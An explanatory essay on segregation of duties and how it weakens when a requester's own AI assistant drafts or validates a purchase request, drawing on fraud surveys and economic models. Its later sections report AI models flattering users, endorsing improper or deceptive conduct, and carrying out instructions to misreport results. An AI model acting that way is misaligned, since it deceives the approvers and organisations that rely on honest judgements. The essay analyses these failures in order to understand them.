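# Segregation of duties when the requester's own AI validates the request

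## What segregation of duties is and what it is for

Segregation of duties divides a transaction among several people so that no single person can start, approve, carry out and conceal it. Companies, banks and public bodies apply it to payments, purchases, payroll, access to computer systems and changes to software. Computer scientists usually call it separation of duty. It is part of internal control, the procedures an organisation uses to protect its assets and keep its records accurate. The main internal control frameworks include it, among them the one from COSO, a committee of American accounting and finance bodies, and GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the "Green Book" for US federal agencies.

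### Four functions and two people

Accountants commonly divide the work of handling a transaction into four functions. Authorisation is the decision to allow the transaction. Custody is control of the asset, such as holding cash or stock or having the power to release a bank transfer. Recording is entering the transaction in the books, and reconciliation is comparing the books with something outside them, such as a bank statement or a stock count. Auditors call these functions incompatible because a person who holds two of them can often use one to commit fraud and the other to hide it. A cashier who also keeps the ledger can pocket a customer's payment and write the debt off as uncollectable. A bookkeeper who also reconciles the bank account can enter a false payment and then mark it as matched.

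In practice, duties are divided into more than four categories. *Segregation of duties*, the New Zealand Serious Fraud Office's guidance page on preventing internal fraud, states that an employee who can create supplier records may not also process invoices, because they could invent a supplier and pay it. An employee who orders assets may not confirm in the accounting system that they arrived. No one may make, approve and reconcile the same credit card payments.

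Conflicts can also arise across systems. The accounting firm BDO points out in *Modernizing Segregation of Duties* (2026) that a user with no conflict inside any single application may still influence several stages of a process that spans many applications. BDO treats the power to change approval paths, or to build and trigger bots, like a traditional access conflict, because someone who can redirect an approval can get a request approved without having the right to approve it.

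Suppose Ana wants her company to buy something for $48,000 from one supplier without asking others to bid. Company policy allows this only if she gives a written reason and Ben approves the purchase. Ana is the requester, Ben is the approver, and her written reason is the justification. The supplier's quotation is source evidence, meaning a record that Ana did not write and cannot easily alter.

Banks call this arrangement maker-checker. One person enters the transaction and another approves it. *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) describes a hand-held device, the RGL250, that enforced this rule in hardware. A clerk typed in a payment instruction, and two officers, one from a Green team and one from a Yellow team, confirmed the details on a small screen, in either order. The device produced an eight-digit code only after both had confirmed, and the receiving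 bank used that code to verify that the instruction was genuine. Several thousand of these units were in use. The clerk never had to log in, because the officers were responsible for checking the clerk's entries and answered for any errors in them, as well as for their own approvals.

### Errors, collusion and the record

The rule does three separate jobs, and an arrangement can do one of them well while failing at the others.

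One purpose of segregation of duties is to catch mistakes. If one in fifty of Ana's requests contains a serious error and Ben catches four in five of those errors, one request in 250 goes through with a serious error. That result depends heavily on Ben's catch rate, which depends on what he checks. If he checks only that the form is complete, he will find empty boxes but miss a wrong price.

Segregation of duties is also meant to prevent fraud. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, give the example of a person who can both create and approve purchase orders, and so can approve a phony order and keep the money. If different people must create and approve orders, the fraud requires at least two conspirators, and each additional conspirator raises the chance that someone talks or gets caught. Nash and Poland described a scheme meant to make conspiracy harder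 still. Managers chose each day which officers from each team would be active, so a clerk could not count on a corrupt friend among the officers being on duty.

The largest current source of figures on collusion is *Occupational Fraud 2026*, for which the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asked its members about the largest case each had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Of the 2,402 usable cases, 49% involved two or more people. The median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more. ACFE suggests that groups do more damage partly because they can get past controls that would stop an individual.

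That is plausible and fits the theory, but the figures cannot prove it. A larger scheme may need more people. The accomplices were also often outsiders. When ACFE asked who else had taken part, 29% of the answers were suppliers and 11% were customers, so a case with two perpetrators may not involve both a requester and an approver. The survey also covers only frauds that were committed and discovered. It therefore misses frauds that people abandoned because they would have needed an accomplice, and deterring those frauds is the main effect the rule is meant to have.

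Finally, segregation of duties leaves a record of who decided. The Massachusetts Comptroller's *How can you support segregation of duties with limited staff?*, which addresses state offices too small to divide every task, calls for "at least two sets of eyes" on each transaction and documented evidence that the second person carried out the review. An auditor can then ask that person two years later why they approved the transaction. The record also gives approvers some reason to read before signing, because they know their names will stay on file.

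### How the idea entered computing

Computer security adopted the principle as separation of privilege, one of eight design principles for protecting stored information that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The idea, which they credit to a 1973 observation by R. Needham, is that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way, and so does a weapons system that fires a nuclear missile only when two people both give the command. When different people hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise what they protect.

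Deception matters in that list because it includes cases where someone else has fooled an honest keyholder. The Serious Fraud Office also lists spoofing, in which a stranger's message appears to come from a trusted source, as a danger of leaving several functions with one employee. If a fraudster posing as the supplier has fooled Ana, Ben may still notice, but he is much less likely to if he sees only Ana's account of what the supplier told her.

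David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney, brought the accountants' version into computer security in 1987. Security research had until then concentrated on military secrecy. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care more about integrity, by which they meant records that nobody has falsified or corrupted. They named two mechanisms that protect it, separation of duty and the well-formed transaction, which is a procedure that changes data only in permitted ways. A workshop met that October to respond to their paper, and NIST published the proceedings as *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

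Clark and Wilson wanted separation of duty because a computer can verify that an invoice record is complete and that its columns add up, but it cannot normally verify that the goods are in the warehouse. People have to make sure the record matches the facts. The system enforces this indirectly by splitting the operation into parts and requiring a different person for each. This method assumes that each person has some contact with the facts. If two people only consult the same record, the second check does not make the record any more likely to match what is in the warehouse.

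### Static and dynamic rules

The obvious way to program the principle is to sort users into fixed roles. Let R be the set of people who may make requests and A the set who may approve them. Static separation requires that the two sets have no member in common:

R ∩ A = ∅

Li, Tripunitara and Bizri state the aim of segregation of duties more generally in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*. A sensitive task must require at least a set number of users, who together hold all the permissions it needs, and no smaller group can hold them all. For a purchase with a requester and an approver, that number is two.

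Static separation is easy to check but awkward in practice. Nash and Poland give the example of a purchasing department in which clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorise payment. A static rule bars an idle officer from helping the clerks with a backlog, and a supervisor from taking over the verification of one difficult invoice. Real offices allow both, but according to Nash and Poland they never allow an officer to verify an invoice that the same officer entered. The restriction applies to the individual invoice and has little to do with job title.

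Dynamic separation captures this. People may belong to both sets, but for every transaction t:

approver(t) ≠ requester(t)

Under the dynamic rule, Ben may request a purchase on Monday and approve Ana's on Tuesday, but he may not approve his own. Any system that satisfies the static rule also satisfies the dynamic one, but the reverse is not true. Most of the dynamic rule's practical appeal comes from allowing arrangements like Ben's, which the static rule forbids.

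Simon and Zurko collected the existing versions of the dynamic rule. The simplest lets a person hold both roles but not use them at the same time. On its own, this would let Ana make her request in the morning, then switch roles and approve it after lunch. Nash and Poland's object-based version forbids anyone to act twice on the same item. An operational version forbids any one person's roles to include permissions for all the steps of a business task. Simon and Zurko added history-based separation, which combines the object-based and operational versions. It lets a person hold permissions for every step and perform several steps on the same item, but not all of them.

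The object-based and history-based versions are equivalent for a task with only two steps, but they differ when there is a third. If a purchase consists of request, approval and payment, the bare history-based definition would let Ana both request and approve it, provided that somebody else paid. An organisation that wants the requester and approver to be different people must therefore state that rule explicitly, as the formula above does.

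Computer systems grant permissions to what Saltzer and Schroeder call principals, which are roughly accounts, and one person may have several. Simon and Zurko therefore insist that duties be separate between users and not merely between accounts, and they would have the system group all the accounts that belong to one person. The full condition in the formula is that the person behind the approving account differs from the person behind the requesting account. If Ana can log in as "ana" and as "purchasing-admin", a system that compares only account names will let her make a request from one account and approve it from the other.

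Most US federal systems now work under the version of segregation of duties in control AC-5 of *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). AC-5 requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and to define access authorisations that support the separation. According to the accompanying discussion, the purpose is to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion". The discussion adds that staff who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions, and that organisations should look for conflicts across all their systems as well as within each one. NIST's minor revision of the catalogue in August 2025 did not change AC-5.

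A companion control, AC-3(2), requires two authorised individuals to approve certain sensitive actions when they are carried out. The control's text, as reproduced in G5 Cyber Security's *NIST SP 800-53*, also suggests rotating this duty to make collusion harder.

### Two identities or two judgements

All of these rules, from the two keys to AC-5, concern who acts. The practical reason is that a computer can check this instantly and without error, but has no comparable way to check whether the second user thought about the request. Nash and Poland's proposed implementation, for example, labels each invoice with a space for the user who performed each type of transaction on it, and refuses any user whose name already appears in another space.

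Formal and substantive separation usually occur together, but one can exist without the other. Separation is formal when the record shows different identities for the request and the approval. It is substantive when two people have each judged the request and the second could have rejected it.

Suppose that Ben reports to Ana, who writes his appraisals and decides his bonus. She sends him the $48,000 request with a note that she has already settled things with the supplier, and Ben, who has never turned her down, approves it without opening the quotation. The log shows two people, two accounts and two timestamps. The approval satisfies the dynamic rule, and also the static rule if Ben's role doesn't allow him to make requests, even though only Ana has judged whether the purchase should go ahead.

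Ben's approval no longer serves two of the rule's three purposes, and it serves the third badly. He will catch no errors, because he did not look for any. Ana could also commit fraud without a conspirator, who would need persuading and might want a share or confess. Ben simply defers to her and knows of nothing to confess. The record of his approval survives, but it would mislead a later auditor, because it shows that he reviewed the purchase when he did not.

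The Serious Fraud Office's tests of whether the control works include confirming that nobody can override or bypass it "even when pressure or coercion is applied". ACFE's examiners named the override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19% of their cases and a lack of management review in another 18%. They reported bullying or intimidation by the perpetrator in 11%. Frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000, against $50,000 for ordinary employees. Senior people control more money, which may explain much of that difference, but they also have more subordinates who are reluctant to question them.

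Nash and Poland's paper contains two routes other than deference, one from a manufacturer's brochure and one that they propose themselves. The makers of the RGL250 suggested that in a small branch one of the managers could also serve as an authorising officer, which meant giving that manager two identities on the device. Even the formal separation is weak in this case, because both identities belong to one person. Nash and Poland inferred that some security authorities had accepted this arrangement because, with adequate outside controls, nobody in so small a branch could conceal an improper switch between roles.

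The other case arises at lunchtime, when Ana has entered an invoice and is also the only person present who may authorise its payment, so the rule blocks her. Nash and Poland's solution is for a colleague who may enter invoices to run her entry again without changing any data. The colleague's name then replaces Ana's on the label, and she is free to authorise the payment. They compare this to crossing out a signature and having someone else re-sign and take over the responsibility. They defend the procedure on the ground that a stricter rule would only drive staff to borrow each other's passwords, and they are probably right. But the software treats a colleague who checks the invoice against the paper original the same as one who just presses the key. In the second case, only Ana has judged the invoice, even though the label names the colleague.

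Formal separation is still useful. It stops the crudest frauds, and a machine can enforce it. It also puts Ben in a position to refuse a request and gives him a motive to do so, because his name is on the approval. But it is only evidence of a second judgement, and the strength of that evidence depends on what the approver saw, what they knew and how free they were to refuse.

### Models, instances and assistants

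So far Ana and Ben have used only an approval form. Many office workers now draft such forms with the help of an AI system, and we need a few terms to describe what happens when they do.

A model is a trained program, like the one behind a chatbot, that takes in text, and often images or files, and produces text in reply. One model can serve millions of people at once. Each running session is an instance, with its own instructions and context. The context is all the input the instance has when it answers, such as the company's instructions, the documents a user has attached and the conversation so far. Only the context and what the model learned in training can affect the answer.

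An assistant is an AI system that works on one party's instructions. If Ana opens a session, describes the purchase and asks for a paragraph to put in the box marked "reason for not seeking bids", the assistant is hers in this sense, even though her employer pays for it and Ben has access to the same product. Its context contains what Ana chose to put there and anything it can look up. If Ben pastes her paragraph into his own session, there will be two instances with separate contexts. The approval log will show two names, even though both instances run on the same model.

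## The argument that the control fails when the requester's AI makes the case

Ana's purchase still needs Ben's approval after she starts using an assistant. She makes the request, he approves it, and together they satisfy every rule that the company's system enforces. The argument that the control can fail anyway has four premises:

1. An approval adds protection only if the requester does not settle the approver's judgement.
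2. Approvers judge mainly from the file in front of them.
3. An assistant working on the requester's instructions now selects and words what goes into that file.
4. Approvers seldom go behind the file, for example by phoning the supplier or looking for a rival offer.

If all four are true, two people sign but one side's judgement decides the matter.

Writers on AI in business more often make a broader complaint. Bird (2026), in *New Tools, Old Rules*, argues that an AI system that recommends an action, carries it out and reports on the result is requester, approver, executor and reviewer at once. Bird is chief security officer at Singulr, which sells software for controlling AI. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) describes an AI that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments. In both cases one identity holds incompatible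 functions, which the ordinary rules already forbid. Ana's assistant does not break those rules because it cannot approve anything.

Newer systems have the same gap. *ContextNest* (2026), a design for controlling which documents AI agents may rely on, requires each document to be published by someone other than its author. The server enforces this rule even if a user's software misbehaves. But a document would still pass this check if the author's assistant wrote it and a colleague published it without reading it.

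A little notation makes the argument clearer. Let F be the set of files that Ana could put together for a bad request, and Y the set of files that Ben would approve. If Ben decides only from the file, he is certain to stop her only if the two sets have no member in common:

F ∩ Y = ∅

Suppose Ana says she is not seeking bids because only this supplier's equipment works with what the company already owns. In fact, a rival's equipment also works and costs $39,000 instead of $48,000. Ana can still assemble a file from her supplier's genuine quotation and a clear paragraph about compatibility. If Ben would approve that file, the bad request goes through without any forgery. An assistant helps Ana arrive at such a file faster, and it can write some that she could not have written herself.

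### What the approver decides from

The first premise rests on the distinction in Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior who knows little about a proposal does best to approve it if her subordinate's interests overlap enough with hers, because the proposal is then worth something to her on average and refusing it is worth nothing. The subordinate therefore has real authority even though the superior keeps formal authority.

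If Ana has real authority over her purchases, Ben's approval catches none of her errors. In the earlier example, the share of requests that go through with a serious error would then rise from one in 250 to one in 50.

Real authority is seldom complete, though. Ben may know that the company plans to close the workshop that wants the equipment, and nothing Ana writes can change that. The premise is true, but how much protection the company loses depends on how much Ben relies on the file to judge the request.

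Many approvals hardly depend on prose. A payment system may compare an invoice with the order and the delivery note, and pay if all three agree. An assistant's well-written justification can't change the result. The argument therefore doesn't cover a large share of routine approvals. It applies mostly to exceptions, because companies tend to ask for a written reason when someone wants them to relax a rule. Examples include Ana's purchase without bids, an urgent payment, and a temporary grant of extra access rights.

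An approver who does rely on the file can still learn from what is missing. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) studied decision makers who depend on verifiable information from people with a stake in the outcome. They found that one interested party may be enough if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what that party wants. Ben will notice that evidence about rival products is missing only if he knows that a request like Ana's should include it, and he must then treat its absence as bad news. Their result also concerns verifiable facts, whereas much of what an assistant adds is emphasis and wording.

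### Hired advocates and honest assistants

Requesters have always written their own justifications, or hired lawyers, consultants and grant writers to write them when enough was at stake. Organisations have coped with this, so it isn't obvious why an AI assistant should matter more.

One reason is that a company might pay a consultant to prepare the case for a $5 million contract, but nobody would have paid one for Ana's $48,000 purchase. Ben could also once take a careful justification as a sign that Ana had thought carefully about the purchase, but he no longer can when her assistant can write one without any effort from her. Unlike an assistant, a lawyer risks professional discipline for knowingly misstating a fact and faces an opponent in court. Nobody prepares the case against Ana's purchase.

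Partisan advice can still help the person who decides. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) modelled an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision maker but starts from a different opinion. In their model, a greater difference of opinion makes the adviser work harder to gather information but reveal less of it. An assistant that Ana has told to make the strongest case may likewise find compatibility tests that a neutral clerk would not have looked for, but leave out the rival supplier.

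The more serious objection is that the assistant may be honest. It might warn Ana that her reason looks weak, suggest that she get another quotation, or persuade her to drop the request. Any of these would improve the control before Ben sees anything. But if Ben stops catching errors because the files look so thorough, the assistant must catch four errors in five, as Ben used to, for the company to catch as many as before.

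It would also have to do this with a user who wants a particular answer, and models tend to agree with their users, which is called sycophancy. Ana also has the last edit, so if the draft says that she has not looked at alternatives, she can delete the sentence. An honest assistant therefore helps most when Ana has made an innocent mistake and wants to know about it, and least when she is trying to deceive Ben.

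### Going behind the file

The best answer to the argument is probably that approvers can demand source evidence. This reduces F, because Ana cannot write the supplier's records herself. But the evidence has to be relevant to the fault. The supplier's quotation proves that the price is $48,000 but contains no information about the rival, so Ben would have to ask for a market comparison or make one himself.

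Whether he bothers depends on what he expects to gain. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior chooses how much effort to put into learning about a project, and stops where

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

In the equation (1 − αe)B = g′(E), B is what the supervisor would earn from her best project, and e is the chance that her subordinate has found out which projects are good. If he recommends his own favourite, she can expect to earn αB. E is the chance that she learns the facts for herself, and g′(E) is the cost of raising that chance slightly. The left side is her benefit from looking into the projects herself. If α is 0.8 and e rises from 0.5 to 0.9, that benefit falls from 0.60B to 0.28B.

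So if Ben thinks assistants have made requesters better prepared, he has less than half as much reason to check their work. He is right only if Ana knows more about the market than she used to, and he can't easily tell from the file whether she does or whether only her writing has improved.

The same model implies that a better-prepared subordinate has less reason to help her superior check. She gains from passing on leads only if she would keep more than a fraction e of her own benefit under the superior's preferred project. A subordinate who would keep 0.6 of her benefit passes on leads when e is 0.5 but not when e is 0.9. Overload and urgency also reduce checking in the model. If assistants let Ana's colleagues submit twice as many requests, Ben has less time for each.

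But AI can also make looking easier, which lowers g′(E). Ben can use his own assistant to search for rival products, which might take minutes instead of an afternoon. The economics doesn't settle whether approvers will check less or more once both sides have assistants. That depends on whether approvers use theirs to look for new facts or merely to get through the queue.

Occasional checks may be enough to keep requesters honest. *Rubber stamp errors*, an online essay on organisational culture, distinguishes two kinds of approver who almost never refuse: those with no real power, and those with so much that nobody submits anything they would reject. Suppose Ben checks one request in ten and a fraud would bring Ana $9,000. She loses on average if getting caught would cost her more than $81,000, and losing her job easily might cost that much.

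This sort of deterrence only works on someone who knows she is doing wrong. If Ana has never heard of the rival supplier, she has no reason to fear a check, and Ben will find the problem one time in ten. Deterrence also fails if she learns from experience that he never looks. The essay warns of subordinates who start from what they want and work backward to an explanation that the approver will find vaguely plausible, which an AI assistant can produce in seconds.

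### Ana's request under four arrangements

Companies can bring an assistant into an approval in several ways, and the argument is much stronger against some than others.

**The assistant drafts the text.** Ana types in the price, the supplier's name and her point about compatibility. The assistant writes a clear paragraph that leaves out the rival, because she never mentioned it and the assistant did not search. Only the third premise, about who selects and words the file, is new here. Ben reads the same kind of document as before and can question it the same way. The danger is that good prose makes him more confident than the facts justify.

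**The assistant issues a verdict.** Ana asks whether her purchase complies with the policy on buying without bids, and attaches the reply, "complies", as a second opinion. This bears on the first premise because the reply looks like an independent judgement. Validation is a check that can come out against the request and whose result the requester does not control, but Ana can discard any answer she dislikes. If the assistant would wrongly clear a bad request 30% of the time, and Ana may ask three times with independent answers, she gets at least one favourable verdict 66% of the time. Ben sees one verdict whether she asked once or three times. He may also check less because someone else seems to have checked already, in which case attaching the verdict is worse than attaching nothing.

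**The approver reads an AI summary.** Ben's system reduces Ana's twelve-page file to five lines. This affects the second and fourth premises, because Ben no longer reads the whole file, let alone checks the facts behind it. If page nine contains an admission that nobody compared other products, the summary may omit it. Much depends on the system's instructions, and a summary that lists missing evidence and reasons to refuse could make Ben a better approver than skimming all twelve pages did. Ben still cannot learn about the rival product from a summary made only from Ana's file, and if the same model wrote the file, the summary may repeat its omissions.

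**An AI approves.** *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark for teams of AI agents with different office roles, includes an agent that approves requests. Its instructions limit it to reading the submitted case and the company's policy documents, and require it to cite them for every decision. Besides approving or rejecting, it can ask for missing documents or for someone else's prior approval. The second and fourth premises describe human habits, but they are part of this agent's design because it must judge from the file alone.

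The agent can send Ana's request back if the policy demands evidence that no rival product would work, but not if it demands only a written reason, which she has supplied. The first premise depends on who controls the agent. An agent that the company instructs may be independent of Ana, but if her own assistant approves the purchase, this is the case Bird describes.

Refusals can also help the requester try again. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system for connecting AI agents to company software. The system saves the details of an action before asking for approval and later carries out exactly what the approver accepted, so the requester cannot change the request after approval. If the approver refuses, the system returns the reasons to the requesting agent, which can use them to plan its next step. This helps an honest requester correct a real fault, but a dishonest one can have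 the assistant reword the file until it passes. An AI approver with no memory of earlier attempts will not recognize the repetition as a warning sign.

### Collusion without an accomplice

Segregation of duties is meant to force a dishonest requester to find an accomplice. In an example from *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985), a worker makes parts, and an engineer samples them and reports the faulty ones to the firm. If the firm pays the engineer a fixed wage, the engineer gains nothing by lying, and the firm learns what the engineer knows. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the two do better by hiding the faults and sharing the gain. If the firm has no other way to observe quality, the engineer is then useless to it. Such collusion requires a covert transfer, which in practice is usually something other than money.

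In Ana's case, Ben has the engineer's role. His approval can become as worthless as the engineer's report, but without any covert transfer. The engineer knows about the faults and conceals them, whereas Ben doesn't know about the rival supplier, so Ana doesn't need to pay him to stay silent. When a dishonest requester faces an honest approver who relies on the file, the assistant makes collusion unnecessary.

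Deference already made the control fail when Ben reported to Ana and approved whatever she sent. An AI assistant may cause the same failure for requesters who have neither seniority nor skill at writing.

If Ana and Ben are conspiring, the assistant helps them less. They still have to find and trust each other, and Ben still wants his share. But Ben can cite the assistant's attached verdict if an auditor later asks why he approved the request, which makes collusion slightly less risky.

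The difference matters because some defences against collusion do nothing about persuasion. Tirole argues that long relationships help coalitions hold together, which would explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants around. Rotating approvers also breaks up friendships, but it will not catch Ana if each new approver reads the same sort of file with the same trust. There is also no accomplice who might confess. The company may have a log of her session with the assistant, but the log will only help if somebody reads it.

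In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) study a variant of Tirole's model that is closer to Ben's situation, in which the worker can pay the supervisor in advance not to monitor. They found that the firm can ignore this danger if monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. Their result doesn't carry over directly, because a persuasive file may get Ana the same inattention without a payment. Still, making it easy for Ben to check the facts would help against both bribery and persuasion.

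### When the argument goes through

The control has failed outright if Ben refuses bad requests no more often than sound ones. A more modest claim is that the gap between those two refusal rates narrows when requesters use assistants. For a given kind of request, that claim needs the following conditions, and evidence could count against each of them:

1. **The approval depends on a written case.** If a fixed rule decides the matter from records that the requester did not write, the assistant's prose makes no difference.
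2. **Requesters with bad requests usually come away from the assistant with a file that approvers accept.** Researchers would have to examine the files that requesters finally submit, because requesters can delete a warning or ask again. The condition fails if assistants often get the fault disclosed or the request withdrawn.
3. **The wording or an attached verdict changes approvers' decisions when the facts stay the same.** An experiment can test this by giving two groups of approvers the same purchase with different text. The argument needs the better text to win more approvals for bad requests, and not merely to make sound ones easier to recognise.
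4. **Approvers rarely look for evidence outside the file, or the evidence they demand does not reveal the fault.** Logs can show whether they opened the quotation, though not whether they understood it.
5. **Any AI on the approver's side depends on the requester's file or misses the same faults as the requester's assistant.** If it finds the $39,000 offer and Ben acts on it, the control is stronger than it was before either of them used AI.

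## Asking one's own AI whether a request is proper

Before sending her request to Ben, Ana can paste it into her assistant and ask whether it complies with the company's policy on buying without bids. This is consultation, in which the person asking may ignore the advice, or repeat or reword the question. If the answer is no, Ana can drop the purchase or fix the problem. She can also ask again in different words, or send the request anyway without telling Ben that she asked. Validation rules out asking again and sending the request anyway. If the policy requires a compliance officer to validate her request and the officer refuses it, the request stops there, even if Ana disagrees.

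If Ana can discard the assistant's answer, it is only a consultation, even though the assistant may well apply the policy more carefully than a busy compliance officer would.

A record of a consultation can still be mistaken for validation because the two documents look alike. Ana's printout cites the right paragraph of the policy, concludes "complies" and comes from a system the company bought. It doesn't show how many times she asked or which facts she left out. A compliance officer who hears the same question from Ana five times will remember the earlier requests and may wonder why she keeps asking. An AI assistant often starts a new session with no memory of earlier ones. If it does remember her, it may be more inclined to agree with her. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that such features can increase a model's tendency to agree.

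### How readily assistants agree

The value of Ana's consultation depends on how often an assistant endorses requests it should reject. The closest measurements come from research on sycophancy.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They asked for comments on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, then repeated the request with an added sentence such as "I wrote the argument". The comments became more favourable when the user said they had written or liked the text, and less favourable when the user said they disliked it. In another test, the user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

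Training was part of the cause, because developers commonly train assistants to produce answers that people rate highly. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared, and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Truthfulness also made people more likely to prefer an answer.

Those five models are long obsolete, and most of the tests concerned facts or the quality of a text, whereas Ana is asking whether she may do something. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, came closer to her question by measuring how often 11 models endorsed a user's past or planned conduct. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the conduct 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. On 2,000 posts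 from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful, deceptive or illegal actions. That set included a person who was considering putting a former supervisor's signature on some work and submitting it, which is close to forging an approval.

The Reddit figure looks worse than it is because the human rate it is compared with is 0%, which results from Cheng and colleagues selecting only posts where the community had ruled against the poster. Ana's assistant can also read the rule it is applying, whereas quarrels between friends have no written policy to settle them. That should make unjustified agreement rarer, though it is unclear by how much.

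The benchmark *ELEPHANT* gave models the same moral conflict from each party's point of view, and in 48% of cases the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong. If something similar happens with purchases, an AI could tell Ana that her purchase complies and also tell a colleague who objects to it that the objection is sound.

Developers have since worked on the problem, with uneven results. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh 2026) tested whether 106 models, some released as late as autumn 2026, would confirm choices such as a cat's name or a job offer when they could answer only yes or no. It tested both options in every choice so that a model's own preference would cancel out. Many newer models agreed less when the user ended a statement with "right?" than when the user asked a neutral question. Claude Fable 5's agreement fell by 32 percentage points with "right?" but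 rose by 14 points with "maybe?" When users said they had settled on an option and then asked whether it was better, agreement rose by an average of 24 points, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

So newer models resist one form of leading question, but not leading questions in general. Parikh's choices had no wrong answer, however, and a model may agree about a cat's name more easily than about a breach of policy. Gubailovsky (2026), in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, describes a broader check in which Stanford University researchers repeated tests of 50 published model behaviours on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had practically vanished, but three had grown stronger, including agreeing with the user.

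### What people leave unsaid when they delegate

An assistant's sycophancy can mislead a requester who asks in good faith. A requester who wants a particular answer may also phrase the task so that the assistant does something she would not do herself.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a die. Participants privately watched ten rolls and reported each result, earning one cent for a reported one and up to six cents for a reported six. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine, through one of three interfaces:

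| How participants reported | What they had to specify | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | The result of each roll | About 95% |
| Rules | The number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| Examples | One of three sets of training data: accurate, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
| Goal | A position on a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

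To cheat by giving the machine rules, participants had to write down the lie, for instance by telling it to report a six whenever a two came up. With the dial, they only had to express an interest in profit, and the machine determined what to report. Köbis and colleagues argue that people cheat more when they can avoid thinking of themselves as cheats, and that a vague instruction allows this. In a second experiment, participants could choose whether to delegate, and those who did cheated at almost the same rates.

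Ana talks to her assistant in ordinary language, and the results for that kind of instruction are less alarming. When participants wrote their own instructions, about 25% asked for some cheating by their own account, much as with rules. In the die task, they did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked human agents. The results therefore don't show that 85% of employees would misuse a chat assistant. The appeal of leaving the method open does carry over, however. One participant, quoted in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad." Ana can do something similar by asking for the strongest case that the purchase complies, without mentioning the rival supplier or even finding out whether there is one.

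The experiments also compared how human agents and AI models responded to plainly dishonest instructions. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Four AI models carried out about 95% of them in the die task. In a second task, where participants declared earnings subject to a 35% charge for the Red Cross, the models carried out about 60%. If Ana used to ask a junior colleague to draft her justifications, that colleague might have objected to a dishonest one, and using the assistant instead may remove this small check.

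Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and newer models may refuse more often. An explicit ban on misreporting the die reduced compliance more than a general reminder about honesty did, and it worked best when they attached it to the user's own instruction. For a purchasing assistant, the equivalent would be a ban on claiming, without evidence of a comparison from the user, that no other product works.

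### Asking again

As in the earlier example of three attempts, repetition can defeat a fairly accurate assistant. If it wrongly endorses an improper request 20% of the time and Ana asks five times, with independent answers, the chance of at least one endorsement is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67

Asking again makes the assistant's verdict much less useful to Ben. Suppose that 10% of all requests are improper and that the assistant endorses 95% of proper ones. If everyone must ask exactly once and Ben sees every result, only 2.3% of the endorsed requests are improper. If everyone may ask up to five times and attach the best answer, the figure is 7%, so more than half of the reduction from 10% is lost.

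The 67% figure assumes that the answers are independent, but a model that misreads a policy once will probably misread it again. Let q be the chance that the assistant wrongly endorses a particular request, with an average of 20% across all improper requests. The chance of at least one endorsement in five attempts is then the average of 1 − (1 − q)^5. If the assistant always gives the same answer to the same request, this average is 20%, and Ana gains nothing by asking again. For a case in between, suppose half of the improper requests are blatant, with a q of 2%, and half are borderline, with a q of 38%. In five attempts, Ana would then get at least one endorsement for 10% of the blatant requests and 91% of the borderline ones, or about 50% overall.

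*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) provides some evidence on how consistent real models are. It tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on nearly 3,000 moral dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. When a dilemma was repeated word for word, a model's judgments differed in only 4% to 13% of cases, concentrated in the ambiguous dilemmas. Pasting in an identical request five times would probably give Ana much less than a 67% chance of success.

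Rewording is more effective. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold the same events from a different point of view, 24.3% of the verdicts changed. When they kept the story and changed how they posed the question, a model gave the same verdict under all three formats in only 35.7% of cases. The changes went both ways, and users who added that they had done nothing wrong often made the verdict worse for themselves. But Ana keeps only the answers she likes, so when an attempt makes the verdict worse, she loses only a few seconds.

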